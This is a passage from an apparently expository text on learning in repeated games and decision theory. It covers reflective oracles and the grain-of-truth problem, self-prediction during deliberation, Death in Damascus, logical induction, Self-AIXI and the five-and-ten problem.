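Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players, who might have settled into a predictable exchange of favours and threats. They show that no such exchange can arise when one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. Each player can guarantee an expected payoff of about zero by tossing coins, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than that. If Even were about to show a definite side, Odd would foresee it and win the round, gaining more than this limit allows. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. Even must then be indifferent between a long run of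 heads and a long run of tails, and any small change in Even's payoff from heads would destroy that indifference.

The full theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. If the random changes are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium.

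This depends on the players being perfectly rational. If heads is worth a millionth more to Odd than tails, Odd must always show heads, even though tossing a coin would barely lower its expected payoff. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* drops this requirement. Its players test a hypothesis about their opponents against recent moves and replace it when it fails, and their strategies are only approximately best replies to what they believe.

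### A large class that contains its own best responses

In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed the first large class with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, and they supply one.

The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and a given reflective oracle, including every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. The oracle completes the programs that may never choose an action, so every program gives a proper strategy.

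The class has a grain of truth if it contains both a suitable prior and the best response to that prior. A prior over strategies acts like a single strategy, since it also gives a probability for each next move. Let w(π) be the weight of strategy π, and let π(h) be the probability that π would have made its moves in the history h. The natural prior is the weighted sum Σ w(π)π(h) over all strategies π in the class. If the weights are computable and add up to 1, this prior is in the class.

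The weights that favour simple programs add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. This makes it hard to calculate the next move's probability, which requires dividing by the probability of the past. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that obtains its own source code. Let ζ be the strategy that results when the oracle completes Q. After the history h, Q takes action a with probability

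Σ w(π) × (π(h)/ζ(h)) × π(a | h),

where the sum runs over all strategies in the class. Q gets ζ(h) by asking the oracle about itself. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the oracle assigns the rest, which can only increase the probability of each action. Multiplying by ζ(h) then gives

ζ(h, a) ≥ Σ w(π) π(h, a).

So for every strategy π in the class, ζ assigns each sequence of moves at least w(π) times the probability that π assigns it. Wyeth and colleagues call such a strategy *dominant*. A player who expects the others to behave like ζ has a grain of truth about every opponent whose strategy is in the class.

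A best response to ζ also belongs to the class, because the player can estimate the long-run value of each action and ask the oracle which is higher, as Even did in the one-round game. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies. In any computable repeated game with known rules, if all players model one another as ζ and choose these best responses, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

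If Even and Odd care very little about the future, they end up randomly showing heads about half the time. The randomness again comes from the oracle's answers when the two sides are tied. Each player always has a non-random strategy that would do equally well, but it may lie outside the class.

### When the players don't know the game

Leike and colleagues' main theorem was about players who don't know what game they are in, or even that there are other players. Bayesian best responses can fail in this setting. Suppose Ann thinks the ferry is quite likely to sink, so she always takes the bridge. She never finds out that the ferry is safe and faster, even if her prior includes that possibility.

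*Thompson sampling* makes players explore. Ann draws a hypothesis at random, giving each one a chance equal to the probability she currently assigns it, and acts for a while as if it were true. She then updates her beliefs and draws again. Each period must be long enough that what comes after it makes up only a small fraction of the value still ahead when the period starts. Sooner or later Ann will draw the hypothesis that the ferry is safe, and she will take the ferry.

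If all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can generate, then in any computable game, for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. Some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so these strategies are too. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to sum to 1, because otherwise drawing a hypothesis can fail.

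The theorem only compares a strategy with the best one available from the present position, so if the ferry sinks and Ann can do nothing more, her strategy counts as optimal from then on. And because Thompson sampling is not a best response to the player's own beliefs, the theorem doesn't show that perfectly rational players learn to predict each other. Showing that requires the result for known repeated games.

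### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

The class meets three of Nachbar's four conditions but not purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues list all the programs and define a strategy that uses a different one each round. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle on whether program t would show heads with probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every definite strategy in the class is on the list, and in the round that uses its program, the new strategy is certain to show the opposite side. So no definite strategy in the class takes only actions that the new one might take.

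The new strategy is also on the list. When its own turn comes, it is in the same position as Contrary, and the oracle makes it show heads with probability 1/2, so it is not a definite strategy. Step 4 of the evil-twin argument now fails, because the class can contain a randomising best response without containing any of its definite versions.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply, for a different reason. Programs can only use payoffs that they can compute, and there are countably many of these. A payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them, so a theorem about almost all payoffs does not cover them.

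Computable payoffs alone would not be enough, since an ordinary forecaster would still need luck to reach the exact forecast that makes Odd indifferent. In Wyeth and colleagues' setup, the oracle can also adjust the forecast. The prior includes programs that the oracle has completed, and the oracle has enough freedom in completing them to make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value. This equality doesn't depend on luck, because the oracle's answers are a fixed point that already takes into account every program, including those that contain Odd's payoffs. Foster and Young's players have no such oracle, only their priors and the moves they have seen.

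### What the players gain

Earlier solutions covered only small classes of strategies, such as the grim triggers, so a class containing every computable strategy is a large advance. The theorem also gives a reason to expect Nash equilibria without assuming one from the start. In rock-paper-scissors, someone whose opponent usually shows rock should show paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly. The theorem's players can respond this way, and they still approach an equilibrium if their opponents are learning in the same way.

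However, the players must share an oracle. Nachbar concluded that consistent players need some kind of equilibrium assumption built into what they consider possible, and the shared oracle is such an assumption. If Ann and Ben use different oracles, his strategy may lie outside her class, and the theorem no longer guarantees that she will learn to predict him. If Ben uses no oracle, his strategy is in her class, because the class given by any reflective oracle includes all ordinary computable strategies. Sharing an oracle therefore matters only when both players use one, which is the case the grain of truth problem is about.

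The theorems also don't bound how long learning takes. If Odd's strategy has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in Even's prior, a standard calculation shows that the squared errors in Even's forecasts add up to at most about 347 on average, however long they play. This limits the number of large errors but not when they happen. Odd could toss a fair coin for a billion rounds and then show heads forever, and the first billion rounds would look no different from those of a player who tosses a coin forever.

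Real players also stop at some point. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that when the number of rounds is large but finite, Kalai and Lehrer's condition no longer guarantees that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

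## Predicting one's own choice while making it

In the theorems about repeated games, Even forecasts Odd's next move and then chooses a reply. Even doesn't need a probability for its own move, and some philosophers think nobody can assign a probability to a choice they are still making. Isaac Levi (2007) defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people choosing between options are not certain that they will take, or that they won't take, any particular one. The strong thesis is that they assign no probabilities to taking those options.

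An example in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) shows why the strong thesis is tempting. Neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain to control your thoughts and behaviour, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to. Predictions rest on evidence, while decisions rest on reasons for acting, which is why Ann looks at the weather and the timetable, rather than statistics about herself, when she chooses between the bridge and the ferry.

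Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives the simplest argument against assigning probabilities to one's own options while choosing. Ann takes whichever crossing she prefers, which depends on what she expects to follow from each. She doesn't use the probability that she will take it, so Spohn sees no sense in attributing one to her. He accepts that this rules out probabilities for some other events too. Suppose Ann will be late with probability 0.25 if she takes the bridge and 0.5 if she takes the ferry. If she also gave being late an overall probability of 0.35, she would be committed to giving the bridge 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35. So she can't have an overall probability of being late while she is choosing.

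### Betting on one's own choice

The other main argument uses bets. If Ann will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, decision theorists commonly say that her probability of rain is 0.7. Suppose someone offers her tickets that pay if she takes the ferry. As before, the bridge is worth 5 to her and the ferry 3, so she will switch to the ferry only if she gains more than 2 by doing so.

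| Price | Prize if she takes the ferry | Price ÷ prize | Gain | What Ann does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.67 | 3 | buys, takes the ferry |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | refuses, takes the bridge |
| 96 | 99 | 0.97 | 3 | buys, takes the ferry |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 | refuses, takes the bridge |

She pays 97% of the prize for one ticket but refuses another at 40% of its prize, so no single probability of her taking the ferry can explain both choices. She can make sure of winning, so only the gain matters to her.

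Levi considers tickets on the option Ann already prefers, the bridge. Even if a ticket costs as much as it pays, she can buy it, take the bridge and lose nothing, so she would pay up to the full prize. If that price measured her probability of taking the bridge, she would be certain that she will take it. But Levi holds that something she is certain she won't do is no longer an option. She would then have only one option left, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

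Rabinowicz objects that buying a ticket is not the same as deciding to take the bridge. A driver behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Likewise, Ann shouldn't pay as much as the prize for the ticket if she might then take the ferry. Levi answers that the ticket and the crossing form a single choice, so she cannot be in doubt about half of it. His calculation then holds, but the price shows only which combination she prefers, not how likely she thought the bridge was before anyone offered her a ticket.

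Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities are not always betting prices. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, agrees, and gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, just as a public forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. This is a good reply to both betting arguments, because if a bet changes a probability, we should distrust the bet as a measure of it rather than conclude that the probability doesn't exist.

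Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change Ann's motives. She agrees to a price for a ticket before she learns whether she must buy or sell it, and she has no idea which is more likely. Suppose the ticket pays 10 if she takes the bridge, and she gives the bridge a probability of 0.6. At a price of 5 she would lose 1 on average if she had to sell, and at a price of 7 she would lose 1 on average if she had to buy. If she guards against the worse case, she accepts only a price of 6, which reveals her probability of 0.6. Rabinowicz admits that few real bets are like this, but the example shows that a probability for one's own act can be connected to betting.

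The remaining argument is that probabilities for one's own choices have no use. Rabinowicz suggests that they help people allocate their attention, since Ann needn't think long about an unattractive option she is very unlikely to take. Hájek points out that game theorists use players' probabilities for their own actions in several definitions of equilibrium. He also finds it odd to allow the forecaster a probability for Ann's choice but not Ann herself. She knows her own record as well as the forecaster does, and she can notice which way she is leaning.

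In a 2002 reply to Levi, the philosopher James M. Joyce holds that beliefs about our own decisions are partly self-fulfilling, and that we need them to explain how deciding leads to acting. But he agrees with Levi that these beliefs are not reasons for acting, which means that "I will probably take the bridge, so I should take it" is always a bad argument.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a different claim, that even full information about an agent who does not randomise may not be enough to predict a free choice. An example would be an agent who, like the program Contrary, predicts her own choice and then does the opposite. Such cases limit which predictions can be correct, but they don't show that Ann cannot have a probability for her own choice.

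### Opinions under revision

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a limited version of the strong thesis. Hájek had objected that Ann's probabilities would have to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, although she has learned nothing to justify either change. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure at breakfast that the butler did it, discovered new evidence at lunch, and is now pacing the garden thinking about it. Reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading, because she has suspended her opinion until she finishes thinking.

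Liu and Price's stronger argument draws on Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks Ann whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than into her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what she is about to do, she considers what to do. They imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

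They allow that Ann may remember an earlier probability, or describe a half-formed intention as one, and they think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence (a degree of belief). But they rule out forecasting her choice from evidence about herself while she is making it. Vavova similarly describes the thesis as a ban on taking such evidence into account. This version avoids most of the objections to the strong thesis. But Ann's likely choice is sometimes evidence about the world, and she cannot compare her options properly if she ignores it.

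### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the best-known example in 1978, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) examines it closely. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that names a city, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city. Death filled in the book weeks ago, using very reliable predictions of where the man would be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

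*Causal decision theory* values an action by what it would bring about. Nothing the man does now can change the book, so for each city he asks how likely it is that the book names the other one. His answer depends on where he expects to go.

In *Statistical Death in Damascus*, survival is worth $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are never wrong. Let q be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. This must also be his probability that Death will be waiting there, so staying is worth 1,000q and fleeing is worth 1,000(1 − q) − 1.

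| Probability that he will flee | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 799 | flee |
| 0.4995 | 499.5 | 499.5 | neither |
| 0.8 | 800 | 199 | stay |

The more confident he becomes that he will flee, the more reason he has to stay, and vice versa. Staying and fleeing have equal value when 2,000q = 999, or q = 0.4995. If the journey cost $200 instead of $1, they would have equal value at q = 0.4. He is in the same position as Ann when she wants to avoid an acquaintance, except that he is reacting to his own forecast.

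### How the man's beliefs reach a balance

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treats deliberation as a process in which people repeatedly revise the probabilities of their own actions. The man first calculates his current expectation, which is the average value of the two options weighted by how likely he is to take each. He then raises the probability of the option that is better than this average. If fleeing is better by an amount g, one of Skyrms's rules changes q to

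(kq + g) / (k + g),

where k measures how cautiously he revises. When staying is better, the same formula applies to 1 − q.

Suppose he starts at q = 0.2. His current expectation is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 799 = 319.8, so fleeing is better by g = 479.2. With k = 1,000, q rises to 0.459, then 0.482 and 0.491, approaching 0.4995. With k = 100 he overreacts, and q jumps from 0.2 to 0.862, then 0.119 and 0.886. Armendt notes that beliefs that change continuously always reach the equilibrium in this problem. Beliefs that change in steps may swing back and forth, but they converge if the steps shrink suitably over time.

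Frank Arntzenius and Joyce built on this model. Arntzenius (2008) defines a mixed decision as having certain probabilities for one's actions when deliberation ends, so the man's decision consists in being 49.95% confident that he will flee. Joyce (2012) argues that people should not act until they have taken account of what they can learn about the world from their own inclinations. In this problem, doing so brings the man to the equilibrium, where he may take either option. Armendt thinks causal decision theory reaches much the same result without amendment, because a rational choice should always use all the relevant beliefs a person has at the time.

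Armendt uses this point to answer an objection from Andy Egan. Mary is wondering whether to shoot a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim. At first she thinks she probably won't shoot, so she probably doesn't have the lesion and would probably hit. Causal decision theory then recommends shooting, which Egan finds plainly irrational. Armendt replies that the recommendation holds only given Mary's initial beliefs. Once she is inclined to follow it, she has evidence that she has the lesion and would miss.

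For example, suppose Mary's probability of missing would be 0.1 if she were sure she wouldn't shoot and 0.8 if she were sure she would. Shooting and not shooting are equally good when this probability is 0.5, which happens when her probability of shooting is 4/7. If she stays at this equilibrium, the theory no longer recommends shooting, but it doesn't recommend against it either, so the reply only partly answers Egan's objection.

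### Why the equilibrium doesn't settle the choice

At q = 0.4995, the man in Damascus has no reason to prefer either city, but he still has to choose one. Armendt calls this "picking", as one picks between two identical tins in a shop. The number is his degree of confidence, and he need not flee with that probability, since any way of breaking the tie looks equally good to him. He can't settle on Aleppo in advance, because as soon as he becomes confident that he will go there, Damascus looks better.

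Schwarz also objects that Skyrms's model values the state of indecision as if the man had about an even chance of survival, when in fact the man is certain to die if Death can foresee how his indecision will end. The calculation itself has no error. The man doesn't know which city the book names, so for each city, he gives a probability of about one half to Death being in the other. But he also knows that Death will be in whichever city he picks.

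Two offers show what this can cost him:

- **A ticket that pays if he survives.** An article called *Death in Damascus* credits this example to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Along with the choice of city, the man can buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he lives. At the equilibrium he values it at about $5.50, so he buys it, although he is certain to lose his dollar.
- **A coin that Death cannot predict.** *Dicing with death* discusses this case, which comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. If the man lets the coin choose the city, he really does have an even chance. That is worth 500 − 0.50 = $499.50, minus whatever he pays for the coin. But at the equilibrium each city already seems to be worth $499.50, so he won't pay a cent for it.

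*Evidential decision theory* avoids both results. It values an action by what is likely to happen given that the agent takes it, so going to either city counts as fatal. The man refuses the ticket, pays for the coin if he can get it, and otherwise stays at home and saves the dollar. That seems to be the better advice in this case. But the theory requires a probability for what happens given each action, including any action he is certain he won't take.

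### Sentences about their own price

Skyrms's man knows his own probabilities exactly. A computer program that reasons about itself cannot always do this, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes one that comes close. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

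Because an algorithm sets the prices, some mathematical sentences are about the prices themselves. For each day n, let Lₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.4. If the algorithm prices Lₙ at 0.39, the sentence is true and the ticket is worth 1. If it prices Lₙ at 0.41, the sentence is false and the ticket is worth nothing. No price is correct, but the prices of these sentences still converge:

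1. Suppose that on infinitely many days, the price of Lₙ were below 0.4 by more than some fixed margin, such as 0.01. A trader could buy on those days for less than 0.39, and every ticket would eventually pay 1. Its profits would grow without limit.
2. If the price were above 0.4 by more than the margin on infinitely many days, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling tickets that turn out to be worthless.
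3. Both cases contradict the definition of a logical inductor. The price of Lₙ is therefore within 0.01 of 0.4 on all but finitely many days, and the same argument works for any smaller margin.

A trader would also like to buy at 0.3999 and sell at 0.4001. The rules allow this if the order is a continuous function of the price, as Sceptic's bets were in defensive forecasting. The order must then be zero at some price in between, and if the algorithm sets that price, the trader neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices balances all the orders, and the algorithm approximates such prices.

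Every Lₙ is either true or false, and the algorithm eventually determines which by checking the price it set on day n. By then the price of Lₙ has moved close to 1 or 0. The algorithm is limited only on day n, when it can do no better than a price of about 0.4.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns, with increasing accuracy, what probabilities it currently assigns. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a new sentence each day. In the long run, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that its probability for today's sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8. It can be wrong about probabilities very near the edge of an interval, and nobody can say in advance when its errors will become small. A logical inductor does not choose actions, though, so it has no decisions of its own to predict.

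### An agent that plans with a forecast of itself

Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe an agent that does. It is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI evaluates each action by searching through everything it could do afterwards, on the assumption that it will always make the best choice. The variant, *Self-AIXI*, replaces this search with a forecast of its own behaviour:

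1. It has one prior over environments and another over policies (another word for strategies). The second prior is its self-model.
2. For each action it could take now, it calculates the total reward to expect if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as the self-model predicts.
3. It takes the action with the highest total, then updates the self-model on the action it has just taken.

Suppose Ann can buy a ten-day ferry pass for 8 that saves her 1 on every crossing, and that using it every day would be best. If she planned like AIXI, she would assume that she will use it every day, expect to save 10, and buy it. If she planned like Self-AIXI, with a self-model that predicts she will take the ferry on 60% of the days, she would expect to save only 6 and would not buy it.

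The 2023 paper proves that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but it assumes that the self-model gives positive probability to the policy Self-AIXI follows. This is a grain-of-truth assumption about oneself, and it is as hard to satisfy as the same assumption about other agents. A self-model that covers only computable policies leaves out Self-AIXI's own policy, which no program can carry out exactly.

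Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with the class of strategies they built for players of repeated games, which consists of the strategies a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. The class contains both a self-model that covers all its members and the policy of an agent that plans with that self-model. The agent's beliefs about its own policy are therefore consistent, and some version of the agent is limit-computable.

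The bound on squared errors in Even's forecasts of Odd also applies to the self-model, so its forecasts must become accurate about the moves the agent actually makes.

This doesn't guarantee good choices. If Ann never buys the ferry pass, she never learns how often she would have used it, so the wrong forecast of 60% may never be corrected. Proving that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI therefore requires a further assumption about such forecasts.

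### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its own choices give it no evidence about anybody else's. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues have a single prior over "universes", each describing both the agent and its environment. They predict their own actions the same way they predict everything else.

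This matters when agents resemble each other. Suppose Ann plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section against a copy of herself, and assigns probability m to the copy making the same choice as she does. Given that she cooperates, her expected payoff is 0.75m. Given that she defects, it is 0.25m + (1 − m), or 1 − 0.75m. Cooperating is better if m is above 2/3. Under causal decision theory she would always defect, because her choice cannot affect the copy's, and defecting gives her a payoff 0.25 higher whatever the copy does. Embedded Bayesian agents reason evidentially, so they can cooperate with their copies.

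Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have a general reason to expect such similarities. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 200, but describing an agent and its copy takes a little more than 100. The prior therefore gives far more weight to a particular pair of identical agents than to a particular pair of unrelated ones.

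Their convergence theorem again requires a grain of truth: the agent's prior must give positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself and the way it learns. The agent's forecasts of its observations and its own actions then converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. If every agent meets the condition, their behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others'. This need not resemble a Nash equilibrium, which would require the two copies to defect.

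To meet the condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct the *reflective universal inductor*. It is a mixture of all the universes that programs can generate when they can query an oracle about the mixture's own forecasts. The mixture includes every computable universe, as well as universes containing agents that use the inductor. These agents can therefore learn to predict themselves and one another, but they can plan only approximately because their queries are limited.

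As with Self-AIXI, the guarantee covers only the history that occurs. If Ann takes the bridge every morning, her self-model will come to predict this almost perfectly, but the theorem does not guarantee that she will correctly predict what would happen if she took the ferry.

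## Conditioning on an action that has probability zero

Suppose Ann knows herself so well that she is certain she will take the bridge. To compare her options by evidential decision theory, she needs the probability that she will be late given that she takes the ferry. An hour ago, she gave a probability of 0.4 to taking the ferry and 0.2 to taking it and being late, so the ratio formula gave 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Now both probabilities are zero and the formula gives 0/0, even though she has since learned only about herself and nothing about the ferry.

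Good reasoning alone can give an action probability zero. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers a perfectly rational agent that always takes the act with the higher expected value. It has no chance of taking the worse act, so the worse act has no expected value to compare. One reply is that real agents sometimes slip, which gives every act a positive probability, but Pruss is not fully satisfied with it. Someone who chooses a doughnut over a year of torture may have had no chance of choosing the torture, and the choice still seems rational. Decision theorists also need the perfectly rational agent for other purposes, such as using Good's theorem to argue that under certain conditions more information never makes a rational agent's choices worse on average. This is false of agents who blunder, because they may misuse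 what they learn.

A program can become certain of its own act by reading its source code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that standard Bayesian theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The output of a deterministic program follows logically from its code and its input, so an ideal Bayesian program that knows both already knows what it will do.

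A conditional probability can make sense even when the condition has probability zero. Suppose Ann spins a pointer and then tosses a fair coin. The pointer has probability zero of stopping at exactly 90 degrees, but if it does stop there, the chance of heads is still 1/2. Hájek uses such cases, in which something possible has probability zero, to argue that the ratio formula is not an adequate account of conditional probability. We can work out the chance of heads because we know how coins work, but an agent that relies only on the ratio formula has no way to do so.

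### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose it is certain that it will take the $5:

1. Given that it takes the $5, it expects to get $5.
2. Given that it takes the $10, the ratio formula gives 0/0. Any value is compatible with the agent's other beliefs, so suppose it fills in $0.
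3. Five is more than zero, so it takes the $5.

The agent predicted that it would take the $5 and get $5, and both predictions were correct. Its belief about what it would get by taking the $10 was wrong, but no observation contradicts that belief, because the agent never takes the $10. Any other predicted payoff below $5 for taking the $10 would have had the same effect.

The belief makes itself true, as the rumour about Merton's bank did. But once the run has started, the depositors are right to think that they will lose their money if they leave it in the bank, whereas the agent is wrong to think that it would get nothing by taking the $10.

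*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a post about evidential decision theory (EDT), notes that the opposite outcome is equally consistent. The agent may always take the $10 and believe that something bad would happen if it took the $5. People sometimes think like this too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody who knows they will take the $10 and, when asked what would happen if they took the $5, says they would have to be blind. This absurd prediction is harmless because it only makes the worse option look bad, but the same kind of mistake about the better option would cost them money.

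### A ratio that jumps at zero

The theorems used to show that self-consistent forecasts exist do not rule out the bad outcome. Let x be the probability of an act A, and let y be the probability that A and B both happen. The probability of B given A is y/x. As x shrinks towards zero, this ratio stays at 1 if y always equals x, at 1/2 if y is always half of x, and at 0 if y is always zero. In all three cases x and y both end at zero, so no value assigned to the ratio there would make it continuous. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose choice depends on this ratio.

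We can avoid the division by asking instead for a number r between 0 and 1 that satisfies

r · P(A) = P(A and B).

If P(A) is positive, the only solution is the usual ratio. If P(A) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0, and every r from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The solution set is therefore either a single point or the whole interval, and both are convex. The graph is closed because both sides of the equation vary continuously. Kakutani's theorem therefore applies, so a solution always exists.

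In the five-and-ten problem, let a be the probability that the agent takes the $10. Let r be the probability the agent assigns to getting $10 given that it takes the $10, and s the probability it assigns to getting $5 given that it takes the $5. In each case, the only alternative is getting nothing. The agent always gets the bill it takes, so the two equations are r · a = a and s · (1 − a) = 1 − a. The agent takes the $10 if 10r > 5s and the $5 if 10r < 5s.

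| Chance of taking the $10 | r | s | Value of the $10 | Value of the $5 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 10 | 0 to 5 | yes |
| a between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | no, the agent would always take the $10 |
| a = 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 5 | yes, if r is at most 1/2 |

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the table has at least one consistent row. An agent that always takes the $5 and one that always takes the $10 both satisfy this guarantee. In the last row, only the agent's choice constrains r, and the facts about the $10 bill have no effect on it.

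The bad solution requires a to be exactly zero. If a were one in a million, r would have to be 1 and the agent would want the $10. Several repairs use this, but a positive probability alone does not make the ratio a good basis for choosing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose that our agent takes the $10 only if a ray damages its circuits, and that the damage costs it $50. Given that it takes the $10, it expects $10 − $50 = −$40, so it takes the $5.

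This calculation doesn't divide by zero or use a false probability, since the agent really is damaged whenever it takes the $10. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, if it takes the best action, would pay a significant sum to be reset. The agent's mistake is to base its choice on the correlation between damage and taking the $10, when the damage causes it to take the money and not the other way around.

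### What a reflective oracle answers

An evidential agent that tries to work through every possible world finds a running copy of itself in each one, so it never finishes, like Even and Odd when they simulate each other. A reflective oracle prevents this, but it answers only questions about outputs, so we first have to turn the conditional probability into a program. The obvious way is to sample until the act occurs. Call this program S:

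1. S runs a simulation of the world, including the agent.
2. If the agent takes the $5, S discards the run and starts again.
3. If the agent takes the $10, S outputs 1 if the agent gets $10 and 0 if it doesn't.

If the agent takes the $10 with probability a, S needs 1/a runs on average and outputs 1 with exactly the desired conditional probability. If a is zero, S discards every run and never halts, so the condition that Fallenstein and colleagues set for such programs allows the oracle to use any cutoff from 0 to 1.

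Now let the agent ask the oracle whether S outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, which is the point where a chance of $10 becomes better than a certain $5. It takes the $10 if the answer is yes. Two kinds of oracle are possible:

- **The cutoff for S is 1.** The oracle says yes, the agent takes the $10, and S outputs 1 as the oracle implied.
- **The cutoff for S is 0.** The oracle says no, the agent takes the $5, and S runs forever, so no output contradicts the oracle.

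The post on conditional oracles suggested that a reflective oracle would behave like this, without checking it. (Even avoided the difficulty in matching pennies because its comparison program calculated the payoffs from heads and tails directly, without conditioning on Even's own choice.)

The agent might try to protect itself by checking whether its probability of taking the $10 is zero. Such questions lead to versions of the liar paradox, according to a discussion below the post. Suppose the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above zero, and takes the $5 if the answer is yes and the $10 if it is no. If the probability were positive, the oracle would always answer yes and the agent would never take the $10, so the probability must be zero. The query is then at the cutoff, where the oracle may give either answer, but only a certain yes is consistent with the agent never taking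 the $10. The oracle therefore answers that the agent might take the $10 when it never will, and the check fails in the case it was meant to detect.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Game theorists met a similar problem when they studied what players believe about moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Private-Beliefs Equilibrium*, describe players whose beliefs about their opponents may be false but still predict the observed play correctly. In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* they call this a *subjective equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for the course of play. What the players observe can then only reinforce their beliefs.

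*Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993) extends the idea to players who don't know the rules or payoffs of the game. One of its examples has a single player, who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. Suppose one machine always pays $5, and the other always pays $10. Ann knows about the first but thinks the second either always pays $10, with probability e, or never pays. She values each round at 0.9 of the one before. If she tries the second machine once and then keeps to whichever is better, her average value per round, with later rounds weighted less, is

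10e + (1 − e) × 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 + 5.5e.

This is more than 5 only if e is above 1/11, or about 9%. If she thinks the chance is 5%, she will play the first machine forever and lose $5 a round, even though she is patient, calculates correctly and updates on everything she sees.

Her probabilities for the second machine are well defined, unlike the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem, because they come from her beliefs about machines and don't require her to condition on her own choice. In both cases, though, the poor choice prevents the agent from getting the evidence that would correct it.

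A false belief does less lasting damage if it leads people to try something. *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (2008) compares two kinds of error. The economist Robert Lucas was concerned with governments that adopt a bad policy because they misjudge how the public will react, and the results then give them evidence of their error. A government that wrongly believes a good policy would fail never adopts it, so it never sees evidence that it was wrong. Players can escape such a position only by experimenting enough with actions they would otherwise avoid.

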